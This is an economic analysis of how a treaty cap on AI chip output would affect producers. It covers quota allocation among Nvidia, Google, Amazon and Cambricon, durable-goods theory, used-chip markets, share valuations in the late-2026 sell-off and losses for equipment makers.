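| Past sales | 67.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Current capacity | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Current capacity, with 10% reserved for newcomers | 54 | 27 | 9 |

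Quotas based on past sales favor companies that grew early. Under that rule, the leader makes 16 percent fewer chips than it could, and the challenger makes 44 percent fewer. The choice of base period matters just as much. If Google's share rose from 14 percent to 22 percent in one quarter, using the later quarter as the base would make its quota more than 50 percent larger.

The Chinese designer Cambricon would fare worse. It sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and reportedly aims to sell 500,000 AI chips in 2026. If a cap held every designer to its 2025 sales, Cambricon could make less than a quarter of what it planned. China could also object that American export controls had already reduced its companies' sales, so quotas based on 2025 sales would build the effect of those controls into the treaty. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM to China, and Epoch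 AI found that the share of HBM going to buyers other than the four American designers fell from 36 percent to 15 percent the following quarter. Much of the drop came from Chinese companies, which had stockpiled memory before the rules took effect.

Dividing a cap by current capacity would reward companies that could afford to book early, because most designers' capacity is what they have booked from TSMC and the memory makers. Nvidia would benefit from its large packaging reservations, while Google could not get all the capacity it asked for.

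Suppliers were turning customers away throughout this period. According to IFP, TSMC's C.C. Wei said in November 2025 that he had considered wearing a T-shirt reading "no more wafers." Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. Even Nvidia expected to fall behind its orders, with Huang saying in March 2026, "we are going to be short." A company's bookings therefore reflect its bargaining power as well as its customers' demand.

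Reserving some permits for designers that are just starting, such as OpenAI, would help them but leave fewer permits for companies already selling chips. The reserve would need a rule for takeovers, because an established company could collect reserved permits by buying the newcomers that held them. Nvidia, for example, has effectively acquired Groq, a startup that designed its own AI chips.

If companies could trade permits, the initial division would mainly determine who got paid for them, because permits would tend to move to whichever designer could earn the most from each one. Nvidia might also pay extra to keep permits from a rival, so governments would probably need to limit how many one company could hold.

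### The race for a larger quota

Cartel members often agree that total output should fall but disagree about who should cut. In December 2023, Angola announced that it would leave OPEC after it rejected a lower production target. Under a binding cap on chips, every chip added to one company's quota would likewise come out of another's.

Companies that expect a cap can also lower their own profits before it begins by selling more to gain a larger quota. In the earlier example, two equal rivals each sell 26.7 chips and together earn 1,422 a year. Suppose they learn that a five-year cap of 40 chips a year will start next year, with quotas based on this year's sales. Each chip sold under the cap earns a profit of 40. If either company sells one more chip now, its own annual quota rises by 0.375 chips, which is worth 75 over the five years.

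Both rivals therefore expand until each sells about 42.4 chips. The price falls to 15.2, below the production cost of 20, and together they lose 406 instead of earning 1,422. The cap then raises their combined profit by 178 a year, or 889 in total, which is less than half of the 1,828 they gave up by expanding.

Such a race would be difficult in today's AI chip industry because factories are already full. Companies could compete to book future capacity instead, especially if they expected bookings to count toward their quotas. Governments could prevent most of this by basing quotas on a period that ended before anyone proposed the cap. That works only if companies believe the quotas will not change later. A company that expects governments to recalculate them every few years has a reason to keep building capacity it can't use, so that it can ask for a larger quota next time.

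A fixed base period is hardest on new designers. They have no past sales, so they would have to buy permits, perhaps from companies they hoped to compete with. A newcomer with a much better chip could still afford them if owners were willing to sell. But established designers would get their permits free and could spend the windfall on their next generation of chips.

Luck could greatly affect the size of a company's quota. Meta, for example, said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips. Most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If governments counted chips and let companies upgrade, Meta could replace them with the same number of far more powerful ones, but its quota would be tiny if governments counted operations.

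### When the designer is also the customer

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, according to Epoch AI, so a higher chip price affects them differently than it affects Nvidia.

Suppose a cloud company makes 10 chips for 20 each and buys 2 more at the market price of 40, for a total of 280. A cap then limits it to making 8 and raises the market price to 60. To keep using 12 chips, it has to buy 4, and its total cost rises by 120 to 400. If a designer with the same production costs and quota sold all its chips, its profit would rise by 120, from 200 on 10 chips to 320 on 8.

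The cloud company can recover the money if its own customers pay more. It breaks even if it rents out 6 of its 12 chips and earns an extra 20 on each, and it gains if it rents out more.

Google uses most of its TPU capacity itself, an estimated 75 to 80 percent according to an unnamed expert interviewed by the research firm Third Bridge. But Tunguz quotes Google's chief financial officer as saying that the company first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, with most of the revenue due in 2027. SemiAnalysis reported that one customer, the AI company Anthropic, wanted at least a million TPUs. The more TPUs Google sells or rents to others, the more it could gain from a cap.

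Anthropic is the only large outside user of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and needs far more of them than Amazon does for its own services, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Epoch AI. Amazon could therefore collect much of the gain from a cap by charging higher rent, but only when its contracts allowed it to raise prices. In February 2026, Amazon said that customers would commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of the year, according to IFP.

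Google might not hold the permits for its own chips. It buys TPUs from Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. If the law gave permits to the company that sells the finished chip, Broadcom would hold them and could charge Google more for each TPU.

A cap would also weaken Google's and Amazon's bargaining position with Nvidia. Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, which performs nearly as many operations as the $43,000 B300. If Nvidia raises its prices today, the two companies can order more of their own chips, as long as TSMC and the memory makers have spare capacity. Under a cap, Google and Amazon would need more permits to do this, and Nvidia would own most of them.

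## Would chips already in use compete with new ones?

Yes, chips already in data centers would ease the shortage that a cap creates, especially in its first years, and hold down the price of new chips. But a cap would also keep new chips useful for longer, so buyers would pay more for each one.

### Annual sales and chips in service

Oil is gone once someone burns it, so a lasting cut in production soon cuts consumption by the same amount. But an AI chip works for years, so each year's sales add to the stock of chips in service.

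If producers sell 10 million chips a year and owners keep each one for five years, 50 million chips are in use at a time. Suppose a cap halves sales to 5 million a year. The number in use would eventually fall to 25 million if owners still kept chips for five years, but only to 40 million, a 20 percent drop, if they kept them for eight.

The decline would also take time. If data centers have room and power for 50 million chips, owners could use the 5 million new ones each year to replace their oldest and keep the data centers full for six years. The number of chips in use would not fall to 40 million until the eighth year.

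Counting chips overstates how much the old ones help, because newer chips do more work. If each year's chips do 40 percent more than the previous year's, the 40 million chips under the cap provide 43 percent less computing power than the 50 million without it. The gap would be only 20 percent if chips stopped improving, so the MIRI draft's limits on chip research would make old chips stronger competitors.

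The actual stock of chips is growing fast. Zeoli (2026) calculates in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that if the number of chips in service grows by 50 percent a year and each lasts six years, 61 percent of them are no more than two years old. Few are close to retirement, so keeping them longer would add little at first. If a cap held sales at their current level, the number of chips in service would still more than double within five years. It would be 12 percent below its uncapped level after one year and 71 percent below after five.

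### Why owners retire working chips

Owners usually retire a chip because a newer one would make better use of its space and electricity. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason in either case. Many individual chips served for less time because they were installed after launch.

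Suppose an old chip earns $1 an hour after running costs. A new chip in its place would earn $5 and cost $3 an hour to own, so replacing the old one would raise the owner's hourly profit from $1 to $2. If a cap pushed the cost of owning a new chip up to $4.50, the profit from replacing would be only 50 cents, so the owner would keep the old chip.

Many old chips can still cover their running costs. Zeoli estimates that an A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that owners can move older chips to less demanding work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older chips useful. Ornn sells GPU price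 data, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

Physical wear probably wouldn't stop chips from lasting eight years. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, operators replaced about 0.4 percent of A100s and 0.8 percent of H100s a year, by Zeoli's figures. The H100 rate is based on only about two replacements in less than five months. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's A100s ran at only about 51 percent utilization, so chips in busier data centers may wear out faster.

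The 9 percent annual failure rate that some critics cite is based on interruptions Meta recorded while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and engineers can fix many of those without replacing the card. If 1 percent of chips failed each year, 92 percent would still work after eight years. Interruptions still waste computing time, and Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with them.

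### How long cloud companies expect chips to last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if it is expected to last four years, and $5,000 a year if it is expected to last eight.

Large cloud companies used to assume that servers would last three or four years, and now assume five or six. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half. Alphabet and Microsoft were using six years in June 2026, according to 李, in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. The next month, PYMNTS reported a further change at Microsoft in *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

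The investor Michael Burry says these useful lives are too long, and estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies have different plans for the same equipment and an unrealistic estimate eventually shows up as a loss. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it retired early. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) replies in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment was not worthwhile.

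Zeoli thinks the dispute should be about timing. He estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, will earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two years. But companies record the same depreciation every year.

A cap would make it easier to justify estimates that chips will stay useful for many years. Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life because better chips were arriving quickly, and a cap would slow their arrival. More of a chip's earnings would then come in its later years.

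### What longer lives do to producers' profits

When a cap raises rental prices, producers gain nothing from chips they have already sold. They can gain only from new chips, whose price depends on the total income buyers expect from them.

A chip that earns its owner $10,000 a year after running costs is worth $50,000 if it lasts five years and $80,000 if it lasts eight, ignoring interest. In the example with 50 million chips, if sales halved and chips lasted eight years instead of five, producers' revenue would fall from $500 billion a year to $400 billion. If each chip costs $15,000 to make, profit would fall from $350 billion to $325 billion. Annual earnings per chip would have to rise only about 6 percent to restore the lost profit, which seems likely with a fifth fewer chips in service.

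That example is too favorable to producers, because chips usually earn less as they age. Zeoli calculates that the A100's rental price has fallen by 18 percent a year since 2020. If a chip's earnings fell at that rate from $10,000 in the first year, three extra years of use would raise its value by only 26 percent. Producers' profit would drop from $200 billion to $146 billion, and earnings per chip would have to rise by 24 percent to bring it back to $200 billion. A cap that delayed better chips would slow the decline in earnings and make the extra years more valuable, while accounting for interest would reduce their value.

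### A promise not to flood the market

A company that sells long-lasting products has trouble convincing buyers that it will not sell many more later at a lower price. Coase (1972) argued in *Durability and Monopoly* that this could take away even a monopolist's power over prices. Once the monopolist has sold to the buyers who will pay the most, it can earn more by cutting its price for everyone else. Buyers expect this and wait, so in the extreme case the monopolist can charge no more than its marginal cost, even at the start. Waldman (2004) explains in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* that renting solves the problem, because a company that still owns its earlier products would reduce its own rental income by making too many more.

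Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, turned the idea into a two-period model. Suppose chips last two years and cost 20 each to make, and each chip earns its owner 100 minus the number of chips in service that year. A monopolist would profit most by selling 45 chips in the first year and none in the second. Each chip would earn 55 a year and sell for 110, for a total profit of 4,050.

But in the second year, the monopolist could make another 306 by selling 17.5 more chips at 37.5 each. Buyers who foresee this will pay only 92.5 in the first year. Without a binding promise, the monopolist does best by selling 40 chips at 100 in the first year and 20 more at 40 in the second, for a profit of 3,600.

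Banning chip sales in the second year would raise the monopolist's profit back to 4,050, and limiting them to 10 would raise it to 3,900. Durable products are therefore an exception to the rule that a monopolist cannot gain from a cap. But the monopolist gains only if the cap binds in later years, as a fixed cap on AI chips would if demand kept growing. A limit of 40 chips a year would change nothing in this example, because the monopolist sells only 20 in the second year.

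Buyers also have to believe that the cap will last. If they expected governments to lift it in the second year, they would still pay only 92.5 for one of the first 45 chips.

This benefit may be small for AI chips, because producers already have ways to reassure buyers. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, showed that even a tiny cost of adding capacity lets a monopolist earn as much as if it could commit to a fixed capacity. Chip factories are very expensive. *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* finds that a monopolist keeps some profit if its product wears out. Waldman thinks that contracts or a reputation for steady prices often solve the problem in practice.

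Waldman also notes that contracts work less well for research and new products. Nvidia can hardly promise customers that it won't release a better chip next year, even though each new generation reduces what the last one can earn. A cap on the number of chips would leave that risk in place, but the MIRI draft's research limits would reduce it.

### Alcoa and recycled aluminum

An American court considered competition from old products in an antitrust case against Alcoa, which made more than 90 percent of the new aluminum sold in the United States. Alcoa argued that recycled metal limited its power over prices. Orbach's *The Durapolist Puzzle* describes how Judge Learned Hand rejected this defense in 1945. Hand reasoned that Alcoa knew some of its metal would return to the market and took that into account when deciding how much to make.

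Economists have mostly agreed that Alcoa kept its market power, but they have given different reasons. In 1974 Darius Gaskins pointed to growing demand for aluminum. Peter Swan argued in 1980 that Alcoa's original price already included what the metal would be worth to later users. Valerie Suslow found in 1986 that recycling had added little competition. In 1999 Darren Grant concluded that more than half of Alcoa's aluminum never came back as scrap, and that the company charged customers different prices depending on how likely they were to recycle.

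Gaskins's explanation fits AI chips well because old chips are a small part of a stock that grows by half each year. A cap would eventually slow that growth, but it would also leave fewer used chips to compete with new ones later.

IBM used the same defense in a case about mainframe computers, which an appeals court decided in 1994. The court thought that IBM could predict more easily than Alcoa how many of its old products would compete with its new ones, because mainframes soon become obsolete while people can recycle aluminum again and again.

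How strongly old products compete also depends on how well they replace new ones. Recycled aluminum can do much the same job as new metal, but Waldman points out that no number of used refrigerators adds up to a new one. AI chips are somewhere in between, because software can divide a model among many old chips. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system from 128 used V100s and ran it for a year. Their figures imply that about 375 V100s could match one B200 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The used chips would cost less than the B200, but they need so much electricity that the system makes financial sense only where power is cheap.

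### What old chips sell and rent for

Used chips can lose nearly all their value while they still work. Cao and colleagues found that a V100, which cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018, sold for about $60 in March 2026. The 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. The H100 held its value better, selling for about $18,500 used, compared with roughly $32,000 new in 2024.

These prices are rough. In another comparison, the same paper values an A100 at $5,800. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are sold and that shortages and gluts can move their prices sharply.

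Rental prices show more clearly how a shortage of new chips affects old ones. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Zeoli's figures put one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, recovering to $2.35 by the following March. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that Ornn's hourly price for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 2026. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were reportedly turning to H100s, which by then cost almost half as much to rent as a B200.

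Advertised rental prices can differ from what customers actually pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price of an H100 at $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions.

The shift to H100s shows that old chips compete with new ones, but it did not stop new chips from becoming more expensive to rent. Ornn's price for a B200 was $6.75 an hour in early September. By late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $9.52, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

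One likely reason is that many old chips were already busy. Zeoli cites Alphabet's infrastructure chief as saying that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilization. Owners can get little extra work from chips like these, so under a cap the chips could add to supply mainly by staying in service longer.

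## Could profits rise while share prices fall?

Yes, a cap could raise profits above today's level and still lower share prices if investors had expected even higher profits, because a share price depends on the profits investors expect. Nvidia's profits and share price have already moved in opposite directions without a cap. In November 2026 it reported that its revenue had doubled in a year, yet its shares lost 26 percent in the month to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

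### Growing demand and the uncapped baseline

Demand stayed the same in most of the earlier examples. Suppose instead that it grows, so that the price of a chip equals A minus the number sold, with A at 100 this year and 180 next year. Each chip still costs 20 to make. A monopolist sells 40 chips this year and earns 1,600. If governments freeze output at 40, the price rises to 140 next year and profit triples to 4,800. Without the freeze, the monopolist would have sold 80 chips at 100 each and earned 6,400.

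The monopolist therefore earns much more profit than it did before the freeze, but a quarter less than its uncapped baseline, the profit it would have earned over the same period without a cap. The baseline is the better measure of the cap's effect, because growing demand would have raised profits anyway.

The result changes when producers compete. The table shows their combined profit if governments freeze output at this year's level.

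| Equal producers | Now (A = 100) | A = 180, uncapped | A = 180, frozen | A = 340, uncapped | A = 340, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 4,800 | 25,600 | 11,200 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 5,689 | 5,689 | 22,756 | 14,222 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 19,200 | 15,600 |

When A reaches 180, two rivals earn the same profit with or without the freeze. Three rivals earn more with it, because it stops them from competing away the benefit of higher demand. But by the time A reaches 340, the freeze blocks so many sales that even three rivals would earn more without it.

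In this market, a freeze leaves producers with less profit than they would have earned without it once their combined uncapped sales would exceed the frozen amount multiplied by the number of producers. This holds whether demand grows because each buyer will pay more or because there are more buyers. If uncapped output grew by 75 percent a year, two producers would reach that point after about 15 months and three after about two years.

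A long freeze can cost producers more than they gained at the start. If A rises by 80 each year, three rivals earn 1,200 more in the first year than they would without the freeze, the same in the second and 3,600 less in the third.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap, and demand may fall short of expectations. If A stayed at 100, the frozen monopolist would earn 1,600 with or without the cap. A freeze therefore reduces a monopolist's profit in a boom and offers no protection in a slump, unless the freeze stops the company from building factories that the slump would leave idle.

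### What a share price pays for

Investors pay less for profits that they expect later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $1.10 a year from now is worth $1 today, and $1 every year forever is worth $10. A share price can therefore be split into two parts:

share price = current annual earnings per share / discount rate + value of expected growth

If investors expected the monopolist to earn 1,600 a year forever, they would value it at 16,000. If they expect 6,400 a year from next year on, they value it at 64,000, and the extra 48,000 reflects expected growth. When governments announce the freeze, expected profit drops to 4,800 a year and the company's value falls by 25 percent to 48,000, even though its profit is about to triple from 1,600.

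The next table applies this formula to three chip producers, using a 10 percent discount rate and the latest quarter's earnings multiplied by four.

| Shares | Price | Value of current earnings | Growth as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, at its 52-week high | $243 | $98 | 60% |
| Nvidia, December 4, 2026 | $139 | $108 | 22% |
| TSMC, end of 2025 | about NT$1,550 | about NT$780 | about 50% |
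| SK hynix, December 1, 2026 | 1.26 million won | about 3.6 million won | negative |

NVIDIA reported earnings of $2.70 per share for the October quarter and $2.46 for the previous quarter. The high of $243 comes from IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). The December price is inferred from the next session's price and percentage fall, as given in Morningstar's *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026).

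Between the high and December 4, the value of Nvidia's current earnings rose by about $10 a share, while the value of expected growth fell from $145 to $31. By this measure, the whole drop in the share price came from lower expectations of growth.

These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. Growth accounts for 3 percent of Nvidia's December price at a rate of 8 percent and 35 percent at a rate of 12 percent. Nvidia's earnings may also change. On December 4 the company delayed its quarterly filing because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls and said investors should no longer rely on its auditor's earlier reports. Analysts at Bernstein said the delay might reflect executives' behavior more than errors in the accounts.

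SK hynix is the opposite case. At its December 1 closing price, reported in Lee (2026), *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*, its shares traded at only about 3.5 times annualized earnings, assuming tax takes a quarter of operating profit and the company has about 700 million shares. That price would make sense if investors expected profit to fall by about two-thirds and stay at that lower level.

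A cap that kept memory scarce could therefore raise SK hynix's share price without raising its profit above today's level, by making that profit last longer. If the cap shifted the scarcity to another part of the supply chain, it would cause the fall in profit that investors already fear.

The effect on TSMC's share price is harder to predict. At the end of 2025, its shares cost about 20 times annualized earnings, and expected growth accounted for about half of that price. The sell-off since then may have reduced that proportion. TSMC also charges less than it could. If a cap led it to raise prices sharply, higher current earnings could offset more of the lost growth than the table suggests.

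### How much extra profit would make up for lost growth?

If a cap froze Nvidia's output, its profit would have to rise by about 28 percent and stay there to justify the December share price. With the same number of chips and the same costs, chip prices would have to rise by about 19 percent. To justify the share price at its 52-week high, profit would have had to rise by almost 150 percent. The sell-off has made it much easier for a cap to leave shareholders no worse off.

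Nvidia could cut some spending under a treaty that restricted chip research, but this would not help much. Its operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, so cutting them to zero would have raised operating profit by only 12 percent. It could also return more cash. The formula treats all earnings as available to shareholders, whereas Nvidia paid out $28.1 billion of its $65.3 billion net income that quarter.

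Shareholders who believe Nvidia's own forecast have more to lose. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company raised its growth forecast for that year to about 75 percent, and that management cited rising demand and more support from suppliers. A binding cap would make the extra supplies useless.

Revenue has risen throughout the current fiscal year, so the forecast is roughly 60 percent above the October quarter's annualized revenue. If Nvidia met the forecast with the same profit margin and then stopped growing, its shares would be worth about $173 at a 10 percent discount rate, but investors were paying about $139. They may have doubted the forecast, expected profits to fall later, or wanted a higher return because of the trouble over the accounts.

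### Promises to buy

Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments protect it while parts are scarce, but under a cap it would have to pay even for parts it could not use. If the cap applied to finished accelerators, memory makers could still deliver everything they had promised, so Nvidia might have no legal excuse for refusing to pay.

Nvidia's losses would depend on how tight the cap was. A freeze at current output might waste little, because Nvidia could still use up its supply commitments within four years if suppliers agreed to spread out deliveries planned for rapid growth. A cap at half of current output would leave about $156 billion of supplies unused after four years, equal to two quarters of operating profit.

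It could resell some of them, but parts designed for one generation of chips lose value quickly. US export rules caused a smaller loss of this kind in 2025, when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips that covered both stock it held and supplies it had agreed to buy.

Some commitments also pay for new capacity. Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics that it says support more production of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. If a cap took effect after the suppliers had expanded, Nvidia and the suppliers would have paid for growth that the law no longer allowed. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments, including those to customers, at $540 billion.

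### How share prices have reacted to news

No government has announced a binding cap on AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from news about demand, export controls and shortages.

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to rival leading American ones while using far less computing power. Nvidia's current profits had not changed, but investors came to expect that AI companies would need fewer chips. The timing is a little odd, since the model had been out for a week. The shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

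Nvidia's shares have reacted unevenly to export controls. They fell about 2 percent on January 13, 2025, when the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion framework, and rose about 3 percent that May on news that the Trump administration would rescind it. They fell about 7 percent in April 2025 after the government began to require licenses for H20 exports to China, though tariffs were also unsettling markets that month. Because export controls redirect chips rather than limit their number, these reactions are a poor guide to how share prices would respond to a cap.

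Memory shares have risen on news of a lasting shortage. On October 28, 2026, SK hynix forecast that chip shortages would continue through 2030. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, rose 6.63 percent that day, led by chip stocks, according to Lee (2026), in *SK hynix eases AI peak fears, pushing KOSPI above 6,000*. SK hynix also reported record earnings and announced plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, so the forecast does not explain the whole rise. Investors also welcomed evidence of strong demand, which a cap would not create.

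Nvidia's shares, by contrast, rose over 4 percent in late trading on November 17 after the company raised its sales growth forecast, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). But its quarterly results had also beaten analysts' estimates.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Chip stocks fell by more than 10 percent in both October and November 2026, their first consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008 (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). By December 4, the PHLX Semiconductor Index was 36 percent below its June record, though still about 32 percent above its level at the start of the year. The table shows some of the index's worst days.

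| Date | Change in index | News around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 5 | −12.25% | Fears about AI spending and data centers |
| November 20 | −10.73% | Doubts about returns on AI investment |
| November 24 | −7.88% | Selling after a one-day rally |
| December 4 | −6.40% | Reported revenue shortfall at OpenAI |

The fall spread well beyond Nvidia. *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (International Business Times, 2026) described double-digit losses on November 5 at major chipmakers and equipment suppliers. Samsung and SK hynix dropped about 10 percent during trading the next day, according to *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* (Choi, 2026). On November 20, Taiwan's benchmark index lost 6.23 percent and the KOSPI lost 5.21 percent, according to *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (Lee, 2026).

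The December 4 drop is the clearest example of how news about future demand can affect chip shares. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below its internal target. If AI companies earn less than they planned, they may order fewer chips in later years, even if producers are sold out now.

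Nvidia's own troubles make its share price harder to interpret. Jensen Huang resigned as CEO in November after a personal scandal. Peck (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the board reinstated him on November 23, after President Trump had urged it to. *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026) reported that the shares rose 31 percent in premarket trading that day. Chip stocks lost most of their gains the next day (Ehsan (2026), *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). In early December, investors in Seoul were also nervous about a Senate hearing, after reports that Huang had acknowledged that AI chips had been diverted to China (Park (2026), *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs*).

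Comparing Nvidia with its rivals helps separate Nvidia's own problems from doubts about AI. After Huang resigned, Nvidia closed down 4.34 percent while Broadcom and AMD rose more than 5 percent, according to a headline carried by 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). On December 4, all three fell by about 8 percent, though only Nvidia had delayed its accounts, so worries about AI demand probably explain most of that day's fall.

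Even a serious cap proposal might have no visible effect on share prices in a market this volatile. If a cap would reduce a company's value by 20 percent, and a news report raised investors' estimate of the cap's likelihood from 2 percent to 7 percent, the shares should fall by only about 1 percent. The chip index moved by more than that on each of the first three trading days after December 1 (2.6, 3.9 and 6.4 percent), based on figures from Ehsan and EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

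### Managers paid in shares

Executives at American chip companies receive much of their pay in shares, usually spread over several years. If a cap permanently raised Nvidia's profit by 15 percent but ended its growth, each share would be worth about $124 instead of $139 at a 10 percent discount rate. An executive with 100,000 shares would lose about $1.5 million while the company reported record profits.

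The share price would also fall before profits rose. It would drop as soon as investors believed that governments would impose the cap, perhaps years before the cap had much effect on profits. An executive about to sell shares or retire would have little reason to wait for the higher earnings. Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a set price, could become worthless if the share price fell below that level. Ordinary employees who receive shares would lose money too, and some might leave for companies that could still grow.

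How executives and employees are paid can weaken or reverse this effect. Nvidia has tied some executive share awards to annual operating profit and others to how its shares perform against the S&P 500 over three years. A cap could increase the number of shares paid out under the profit target while making each one worth less. SK hynix agreed with its union in 2025 to put 10 percent of annual operating profit into bonuses, so its employees would benefit from higher profits even if the share price fell.

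## What would equipment and materials suppliers lose?

Equipment makers could lose most of their sales of new machines if a cap froze chip output at today's level, because chipmakers buy machines mainly to expand. Materials suppliers would lose much less. Their sales depend on how many chips factories make, so they would lose future growth but keep roughly their current sales.

### Growth and replacement

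Suppose the world's AI chip factories contain 100 machines, capacity grows by 30 percent a year, and 10 percent of the machines need replacing each year. Chipmakers buy 40 machines this year, 30 to expand and 10 as replacements. If governments freeze output, chipmakers need only the 10 replacements, so machine sales fall by three-quarters even though factories make as many chips as before.

Economists call this the acceleration principle (the name has nothing to do with AI accelerators). Under a freeze, the share of machine sales lost is:

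growth rate / (growth rate + replacement rate)

The loss is larger when machines last longer. If only 2 percent needed replacing each year, sales would fall from 32 machines to 2, or by 94 percent. Lithography may be closer to this case, since ASML has said that more than 90 percent of the machines it sold over about three decades are still in use.

The loss also grows over time. Without the freeze, factories would buy 52 machines in the second year and about 68 in the third, rather than the 10 a year they would buy under it.

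A cap that let capacity grow by 10 percent a year would only halve this year's equipment sales. But a cap 20 percent below current output would leave chipmakers with 20 spare machines. They could go without new ones for two years, and any spares they sold would compete with new machines.

### Five companies

Five companies dominate chipmaking equipment. ASML makes lithography machines. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines that add layers of material to a wafer and etch patterns into them. KLA, also American, makes machines that detect defects.

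All five also earn money by repairing, upgrading and supplying parts for machines they have already sold. This income would hold up better under a freeze. Service and upgrades brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). At Applied Materials, services accounted for $1.9 billion of the $10.41 billion in sales for the quarter to October (金融界, *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元*, 2026).

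The table shows how much total sales would fall if sales of new machines dropped by three-quarters and service income stayed the same.

| Company | Period | Service and upgrades as a share of sales | Fall in total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | July–September 2026 | 28% | 54% |
| Applied Materials | Quarter to October 2026 | 18% | 58% |
| KLA | Year to June 2025 | 22% | 58% |
| Lam Research | Year to June 2025 | 38% | 47% |

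Lam's service figure includes some new machines for older processes, so it makes the company look safer than it is. Tokyo Electron earns a little over a fifth of its sales from service, so its loss would be close to KLA's.

Profits would fall further than sales. ASML's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 57.5 percent in the third quarter, and it had forecast about €1.6 billion in research and overhead costs for that quarter. If those costs and the gross margin stayed the same, a 54 percent fall in sales would reduce its operating profit by about 71 percent. The gross margin would probably fall too, because ASML would have idle factories of its own.

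### How much of the business depends on AI chips

The table assumes that chipmakers buy every new machine to make AI chips, which overstates the loss. The same machine can print processors for both Nvidia and Apple. Equipment makers report sales by type of chip, such as logic (mostly processors) or memory, and none of those categories matches AI accelerators.

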